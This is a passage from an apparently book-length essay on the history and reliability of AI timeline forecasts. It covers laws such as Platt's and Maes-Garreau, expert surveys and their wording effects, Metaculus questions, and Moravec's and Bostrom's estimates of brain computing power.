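A popular explanation for near dates is that forecasters want to live forever. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar hope attached to other technologies. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned their observations into a law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

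Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and compared them with the predictors' dates of birth. Half of the predictions placed the Singularity before the predictor's death, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak support, because a forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, and most forecasts of any kind would fall within that time.

The larger collection allows a stricter test of whether people choose dates close to the end of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters would predict shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted delay, where -1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. Age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala had estimated when each forecaster could expect to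 die, and found that only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of that date.

The strict form of the law therefore fails for human-level AI. It may still hold for mind copying, Maes's subject, because mind copying would save the forecaster's life directly and a human-level machine might not. AI Impacts treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI forecasts in general, and suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect it sooner. Kelly's looser version, in which the date only has to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, is hard to test because anyone under sixty who says "twenty years" will probably satisfy it, whatever their reason for choosing that number.

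### Platt's law

Vinge cited Charles Platt's remark that people had been making claims about AI for thirty years. Later writers turned this remark about the past into a law that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a forecast with a median date about thirty years away, and Yudkowsky (2021) used the law against it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

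The dispute led people to check the law against past forecasts, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, took AI Impacts' plot of past forecasts and added the line they would fall on if everyone always said thirty years. Alexander thought the fit looked pretty good. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, objected that judging the fit by eye ignored the very late dates.

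Barnett then calculated the line of best fit, which did not match the law well and implied that a forecast made around 2020 should look more than thirty years ahead. The standard method of fitting a line squares each forecast's distance from the line, so one forecast that is 200 years off counts as much as a hundred that are 20 years off. When Barnett dropped all dates after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He admitted that this cut-off was arbitrary, and it removed the forecasts that most clearly broke the law.

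Platt's law, then, does not hold for every forecast, but it roughly describes the typical one, though twenty-five years would fit better than thirty. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, likewise found that forecasts made before 2000 and those made since gave fairly similar delays. If the typical delay stays the same, the typical predicted date must move about a year later every year. Alexander thought this was roughly true of the whole period since 1960 but not obviously true after 1980.

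An honest forecaster can give a date that keeps receding. Suppose she thinks there is a 2.3% chance each year that somebody will build a superhuman machine, and she sees no reason to change that estimate. Her median date is thirty years away. If nobody has built the machine after ten years, her median date will still be thirty years away, and it will stay thirty years away for as long as she waits. If she is at fault, it is for learning nothing in those ten years about whether the chance was rising.

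The recent record does not fit the law. Legg has kept his date fixed, although he now attaches it to a lower standard, and Hassabis moved his several years earlier within a few months. The Decoder reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their date for a demanding kind of AGI from the middle of 2057 to October 2031 within a single year. That is about twenty-five years earlier, whereas a date that stayed a constant distance away would have moved one year later.

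### The attraction of twenty years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested why forecasters so often choose twenty years. Grace's notes on the book quote him calling it "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". Twenty years is near enough to command attention, and far enough off that a series of breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might have happened by then. A forecast of five or ten years would be harder to defend, because most of the technologies that will matter that soon are already in use, and a listener can ask to see them. Few people will listen to a forecaster who says a hundred years, although that forecaster won't be contradicted.

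Another explanation is that these forecasts suit researchers' careers. A researcher who predicts AI in fifteen to twenty-five years gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and will have retired, or nearly so, before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. Like the Maes–Garreau law, this implies that older forecasters should name nearer dates, since they have fewer working years left. The near-zero correlation with age therefore counts against this explanation too, at least if forecasters are supposed to aim for their own retirement. Bostrom's account does not have this problem, because a twenty-year forecast attracts the same attention whether the forecaster is thirty or sixty.

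Neither explanation has direct evidence of what the forecasters were thinking, and a popular answer can still be right. If somebody builds a human-level machine in 2035, a forecast of "about twenty years" made in 2015 will have been accurate, even though the same forecast was wrong in 1965.

### Whose forecasts get recorded

A collection of published forecasts over-represents people who expect AI soon, even if every forecaster is sincere. Someone who thinks human-level machines are close is more likely to choose a career in building them, while people who think they are two centuries away seldom write books about them. Editors also prefer startling claims, and readers remember them longer.

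Grace tried to measure the effect by comparing public statements with survey answers from similar people, since surveys also include those who would never have volunteered a date. In a comparison she called very cursory, the dates given in surveys were 0 to 23 years later. AGI researchers' forecasts also looked like the more optimistic half of forecasts by AI researchers in general. She concluded that this kind of selection could plausibly shift the median forecast by a few decades, but probably not by more.

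AGI researchers predict earlier dates than their colleagues, but this may not be bias. People who work on a problem every day may see promise in it that others miss. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson also observed that researchers who remember the field's old embarrassments try to stay respectable by talking about more modest goals, which could make their dates too late.

Selection also affects how bad the early field's record looks. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous because they were bold, and they may not have been typical. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled experts in the early 1970s, the most common answer was that a computer with adult human intelligence was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser considers this a good result, although "more than fifty years" has no upper limit.

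### What a bad record proves

Suppose a forecaster announces every January from 1960 onwards that human-level AI is twenty years away, and somebody builds it in January 2040. By the end of 2019, forty of her forecasts have come due and all of them have failed, but the one she makes in January 2020 is correct. She would have said "twenty years" regardless of progress in AI research, so her forty failures were no reason to think in 2020 that human-level AI was far away, nor will the correct forecast show that she had any skill.

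Suppose that her neighbour announces every January that AI is more than twenty years away. By the end of 2039, sixty of his forecasts have come due, and all of them were right. AI arrives the next month, which makes his last twenty forecasts wrong. His long record of success was worth no more than hers, because he too would have said the same thing whatever the evidence.

A run of failed forecasts is therefore a good reason to distrust the forecaster's method and any new forecast that uses it, but concluding that the event is far off requires a further argument. A reader might give AI a 15% chance of arriving within twenty years on her own reading of the evidence, then raise this to 30% because confident researchers told her it was close. If she learns that such researchers have a dreadful record, she should go back to about 15%, but their errors give her no reason to go down to 1%.

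Past failures are some evidence of how hard the problem is. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. When that did not happen, it was sensible to conclude that the task was harder than he had supposed and to expect a later date. But his error mainly shows how much work remained in 1965, and is only weak evidence of how much remains after sixty more years of research.

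Forecasts can also be too late. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Thirteen named years between 1992 and 1995, and one correctly said 1997. Another 28 named later years, eleven of them 2010 or after, and one said it would never happen. Two thirds of these chess programmers were too pessimistic about an event eight years away. Muehlhauser notes that Kurzweil came very close by extrapolating from the steady improvement in the programs' play.

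Cotra's forecast may turn out to be another case. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that her median, in the early 2050s, was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast researchers would find more efficient methods. His judgment can't be confirmed yet, because no human-level machine exists. Many of her critics had argued that because her model might be wrong, people could keep assuming nothing unusual would happen. Alexander calls this a fallacy, since the model could be wrong in either direction.

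Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the failed forecasts they studied that people should be much less certain of any date, but they did not recommend a later one. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that nobody was entitled to be 70% confident that AI would come within thirty years, or 70% confident that it would take more than a hundred. Those limits allow a wide range of opinion, since a person could respect both and give AI either a 10% or a 60% chance of arriving by 2043.

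## Surveys of experts and forecasting platforms

Asking everyone on a list the same question can reduce the bias towards people who volunteer forecasts. But most people on the list won't reply, and small changes in the question can move the answers by decades.

### Early polls

In 1972, Donald Michie polled computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and 67 in Britain and America responded. Their median estimate was that computers would have "intelligence at adult human level" in about fifty years, or around 2022. Many chose "more than 50 years," the longest answer he offered.

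Most of the polls over the next four decades took place at conferences. MIRI describes one from AI@50, a 2006 meeting held fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop. Of those who answered, 41% thought computers would need more than fifty years to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said they never would. Many of them were students rather than AI researchers, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference on human-level machine intelligence. Five doubted that anyone would ever build it. The medians for the other thirty were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. People who attend a conference on human-level machines tend to think they can be built, so the difference in audience probably explains much of the difference between the two polls' results.

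Müller and Bostrom tried to reduce this problem by polling four groups in 2012 and 2013, as described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist.

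| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Members of the AGI conferences strongly influenced the 2040 median in the bottom row, because they replied most often and made up 42% of the sample. The medians for the other three groups were eight to ten years later. Individual opinions also differed widely, and a few very distant dates raised the mean for the 50% year to 2081, four decades after the median.

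Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of high-level machine intelligence being achieved. The median answers were 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% among the most cited authors. Few respondents therefore expected a hard takeoff within two years, but most thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty.

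These answers can be combined into a rough forecast for superintelligence. Someone who held the median views would give a 50% chance of high-level machines by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years. That implies at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070, since high-level machines could also arrive after 2040 and takeoff could be quick. For the most cited authors, the same calculation gives at least 25% by 2080.

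### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he wrote to the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for their long records in the field, and 80 replied (41%). He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years, and 25% said never. In *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni described the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

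Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They objected that "more than 25 years" does not mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about risk, although he used their answers to argue that experts saw no threat. His result is also consistent with the poll he was criticising, because anyone who in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence around 2045 and superintelligence some years later would have ticked "more than 25 years".

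Etzioni had asked for one date and no probabilities. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within twenty-five years and a 70% chance of arriving later would have ticked the same box as a fellow who gave it no chance before 2200. The poll is good evidence that few of these researchers expected superintelligence by 2041, but it can't show how many thought it a serious possibility. (Whether "more than 25 years" should reassure anyone is a separate question, which belongs with the case for acting early.)

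### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach from two leading machine-learning conferences held in 2015. They have since repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions, and in 2023 they widened it to six conferences and journals. By their definition, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

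This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. It covers every task instead of most professions, includes physical work, and requires the machine to be cheaper as well as better.

Grace and colleagues ask each person for three points, for example the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. They fit a smooth curve to these, average everyone's curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may not match any respondent's own estimate. If half the researchers gave a 90% chance by 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the average for 2042 would be 50%, though none of them gave that figure.

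| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task, 50% year | Every occupation, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060, so some accounts give the change as thirteen years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, also gives a 10% chance of machines reaching this level by 2027.

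Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian summary, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 50% year moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Over the four surveys the wait fell from 45 years to 37, 24 and then 18, which does not fit Platt's law. The 2042 forecast is also nearly two years old and predates the systems that appeared in 2025 and 2026.

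The 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach some smaller milestones, and a few of those dates have arrived. They expected that in about 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would earn a good grade, but chatbots were doing so by early 2023. This early success is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do every task, because that depends on whichever task turns out to be hardest.

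### What the wording does to the date

The last column of the table comes from another version of the question. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen share of the respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build a machine that does it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a large task, so once machines can do every task they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later in 2016, 69 in 2023, and 56 in 2024.

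In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then to "sit on that for several generations". Probably none of them did, because different people answered the two versions of the question. But they were assigned to the versions at random, so the two groups differed only by chance, and the wording must have caused nearly all of the gap. Most of the people who answered "2047" would presumably have given dates many decades later if they had seen the other version.

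Portfolio reports that the survey team don't know why the gap is so large. One plausible cause is that the people asked when all occupations would be automated had just answered the same question about several particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon. They had also named a job they thought would be among the last to go, so they already had a difficult case in mind. The question about "every task" is more abstract, and someone can answer it from a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

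Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked to name the year for a fixed probability or the probability for a fixed year. In a summary of the 2016 results, Grace reported that researchers asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median answer of forty years, while those asked for the chance in forty years gave a median of 30%. If these researchers had settled views, the second answer would have been about 50%. People consistently give later forecasts when the year is fixed, and the published dates average the two kinds of answer.

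The effects of the two changes can combine. Among people who gave a probability for twenty years ahead, the median was 10% for every task but 0.01% for every occupation, a thousandfold difference. Among those who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was forty years for every task, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a hundred years for every occupation.

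Most respondents apparently have no existing belief about the date and make up an answer when asked. They have a rough feeling that smarter-than-human machines are some decades away, and the number they give depends on how the question is worded. This is understandable, since their work is to improve AI systems and most have never had to forecast anything. In 2023 only about 10% said that the social impacts of such machines had particularly interested them.

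Changes between surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because the wording stays the same. But the effect of the wording varies between surveys, so comparing them doesn't fully remove it. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved two years earlier, while the date for machines being able to do every occupation moved 26 years later. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and this agreement is the best reason to believe that researchers have really changed their minds.

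AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends reporting a range instead of a median. It pools the answers to the two versions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is an improvement because it keeps readers from mistaking the result for a precise date, but it covers only the middle 60% of the probability and averages two sets of answers that can't both be right.

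### Who answers

About nine in ten people invited to take the surveys don't reply, and those who do may be unusual. Grace has defended the surveys against this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid respondents about $50 each, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. A response rate of around 10% is also normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

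Some groups reply less often than others. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave it a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, compared with seventy-four years for those from North America. Nobody has convincingly explained this difference. Because fewer people from Asia reply, the published dates are slightly too late.

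Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as well, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish the size of the difference, but a survey with more company researchers would probably give earlier dates. It is less clear whether those dates would be more accurate, since company researchers see unreleased systems but also have an interest in their employers' success.

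Grace says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She values them mainly because they refute the claim that nobody in the field takes the possibility seriously. The surveys are good enough for that. Question wording can shift the forecasts by fifty years, but that couldn't make the average reach 50% within the century in a field that thought the idea absurd.

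### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, instead recruits people it considers well informed and questions them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of a panel that began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to about sixty "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in politics and economics. Because the same people answer each time, a change in the median is more likely to mean that they have changed their minds.

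In June 2026 the Institute published the panel's forecasts for AGI, gathered that April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

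The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and 2050 was their median date assuming it did. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%.

The experts' date of 2050 is later than the 2042 from AI Impacts, which is odd because the AI Impacts definition includes physical work and is harder to satisfy in that respect. But the Institute's definition refers to occupations, and the AI Impacts respondents who considered occupations said 2098. The experts' answer falls between these two dates, as one might expect if people's answers depend on what the question brings to mind.

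The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress for 2030 and asked its panel of experts what percentage of panel members would choose each as the best match for the state of AI that year. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, which the Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute accepted the point and corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel.

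Experts of this kind have underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Institute ran a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the specialists 24.6%. The Institute concluded from results in 2026 that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

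These errors are a reason to make the panel's date earlier, but nobody knows by how much. The experts may have misjudged benchmarks and still be right that the work of every office profession is much harder than any benchmark. The superforecasters also did worse than the specialists in the tournament, which is evidence against the idea that general forecasting skill can replace knowledge of the field.

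### Metaculus

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It scores users once a question closes, so scores on a question about AGI will come too late to help readers decide which forecasters to trust.

After their sudden drop to 2031, the forecasts for the first "general AI" changed much less. The median was still 2031 at the start of 2025, according to a review by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. Over the following year it moved to 2033, and by late July 2026 it was back to October 2032, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people. The median stayed within a range of about two years, a far smaller difference than the one made by wording in the AI Impacts surveys.

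The criteria for this question are unusually concrete. A single system has to do all of the following.

- It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and sound with judges who are trying to expose it.
- It must control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.
- It must average at least 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%.
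- It must solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Someone must also announce the result publicly. A system could meet these conditions without being able to do most jobs, and a system that was brilliant at science but had no robot would fail them. The date therefore forecasts something different from human-level machine intelligence as most surveys define it, which could arrive earlier or later.

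In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of August 2028 for an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general AI". The system must pass a text-only Turing test and a test of understanding ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and succeed at the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Language models have long been able to do most of this, but the same system must do all of it. The Turing test must also follow the rules of the Loebner Prize, a competition that lapsed after 2019, so a late date may partly reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the tests.

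*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that prediction platforms point to the 2030s while the 2023 survey of researchers points to 2047. Some of this difference comes from the definitions used and some from who makes the forecasts, since Metaculus users volunteer to forecast AI and many follow the subject closely.

### Few questions about superintelligence

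Nearly all of these dates are for human-level machines. Apart from Müller and Bostrom, and Etzioni, few pollsters have asked about superintelligence, and those who do usually ask how soon it would follow a human-level machine. The AI Impacts respondents of 2016 gave a median 10% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 50% within thirty. By 2022 the second figure had risen to 60%. But Grace and colleagues counted machines as "vastly better" if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine no cleverer than a good engineer would therefore count if it cost almost nothing to run, though Bostrom would not call it superintelligence.

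The 2016 respondents also judged a version of Good's argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these respondents, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely. Their median estimates were an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence and a 20% chance that it would do so within two years.

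In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews directly asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI when they expected superintelligence, defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, 12.7% expected it in more than twenty-five, and 5.9% believed it already existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

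The same researchers expected AGI much sooner. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. That puts the median between 2029 and 2031, more than ten years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. The poll's later date and easier definition could both contribute to the difference. With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift any of these percentages by up to ten points, and the 5.9% who think that superintelligence is already here are about six people.

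## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Most of the researchers who answered the surveys had no method for choosing a date. The Singularity advocates, writers who thought the Singularity likely and wanted people to prepare for it or pursue it, usually had one. They estimated how many operations a second (ops) the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speed to find the year when computers would reach that number. To this date, the date of hardware parity, they added some time for writing the software.

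A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date relatively little. If computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. An estimate that is a thousand times too low therefore makes the forecast only ten to fifteen years too early.

Vinge's 1993 paper described an August 1992 workshop where researchers disagreed widely about how close computers were to matching the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated in 1988 that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the machines might be ten billion times too slow. Even that gap would close in about fifty years if speeds kept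 doubling every 18 months, but Vinge expected that the doubling would stop before then if the gap was that large.

### Two estimates of the brain

Moravec explained his estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it does and engineers had written programs that do something similar.

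1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does this about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second, or 10^9.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14.

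Moravec's last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. He scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neurons would give 10^12 ops, a hundredth of his estimate. He also had to assume that programmers can imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina.

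Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was doing the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 ops, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and almost any other fraction would have seemed plausible too. The ops needed for a task also depend heavily on how good the program is, and later chess programs needed much less computing. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

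In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a higher estimate by counting signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses (connections) per neuron, 10^2 signals a second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to overcome noise, making many of their signals redundant.

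The two estimates are so far apart because they describe different programs. Bostrom's higher figure is for a computer that simulates every neuron. Moravec's allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind an efficient program that does the job of a thousand neurons at once without simulating each one. To write such a program, researchers have to know what that job is. They knew this for the retina but not for most of the cortex. Bostrom pointed out that if people can't work this out without building a whole artificial brain, the efficient program will become possible only after human-level AI exists.

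Simulating neurons in more detail raises the figure again. In 2005 the Blue Brain project in Switzerland set out to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons, including their electrical channels, on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 ops. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, although his own count of 10^11 neurons would give ten times that figure. Such estimates have no upper limit, since neuroscientists can always simulate more of the chemistry, and nobody knows how much of it matters for thinking.

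### From ops to a year

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 ops. To reach an estimate of 10^14 ops for the brain, a computer has to be about 67 times faster, which takes 6.1 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 67).

| Brain estimate (ops) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's stated range |
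|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015–2024 |

His stated range for the higher estimate matches 2.5 × 10^17, so he seems to have rounded the number in the text but not in the calculation. The rounding changes the range by only a year or two.

The doubling time comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would now double every two years. Forecasters applied this law about components to speed, and later to the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Bostrom thought the law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Both ends of his range for the higher estimate fall after that, so they rely on the law beyond the period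 in which he trusted it.

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still concluded that supercomputers would reach 10^17 ops before 2019. He must have counted from Blue Gene, a 10^15 ops machine that IBM was planning for 2005. The same doubling time gives a date around 2027 if the count starts from the fastest computer in 2000.

For the software, Bostrom hoped to copy the principles by which the brain learns. He thought these might be simple, because the cortex is flexible. In one experiment, neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which learned to process vision. In another, people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. If much the same tissue can learn either job, researchers may need to discover only a few learning rules and a rough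 initial layout. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom promised a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. He wrote in a 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Anyone who quoted the paper as a prediction for that year had therefore misread it.

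The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the length of takeoff. Bostrom calculated that if computers keep doubling in speed every two years once human-level AI exists, machines will think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years, even if nobody improves the program. That would be what Vinge called weak superhumanity. The result also depends on the program being able to use the extra speed.

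### Why Moravec expected cheap machines to matter

Moravec tried to predict when about $1,000 would buy enough computing power for human-level AI. He did not think supercomputers would bring it, even when they were fast enough, because nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what an ordinary person can do. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer to match it by 2030. Ten years later, he predicted that cheap machines would reach 10^14 ops in the 2020s.

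Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second. As funding fell, each group bought cheaper computers, which cancelled out the gains in computing power per dollar. By his conversion, a million instructions a second is roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. From 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

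A lack of computing power explains some of the early failures better than others. A robot that has to follow a road from camera images needs a certain amount of computing, and Moravec could list vision tasks that became possible at each level of power. But the early reasoning programs also needed better methods, because their searches grew so quickly that faster computers alone would not have helped much.

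Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. At the rate he saw in 1998, the water would cover the peaks in another half century, or about 2048. That is two decades after he expected cheap hardware to match the brain's computing power.

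### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

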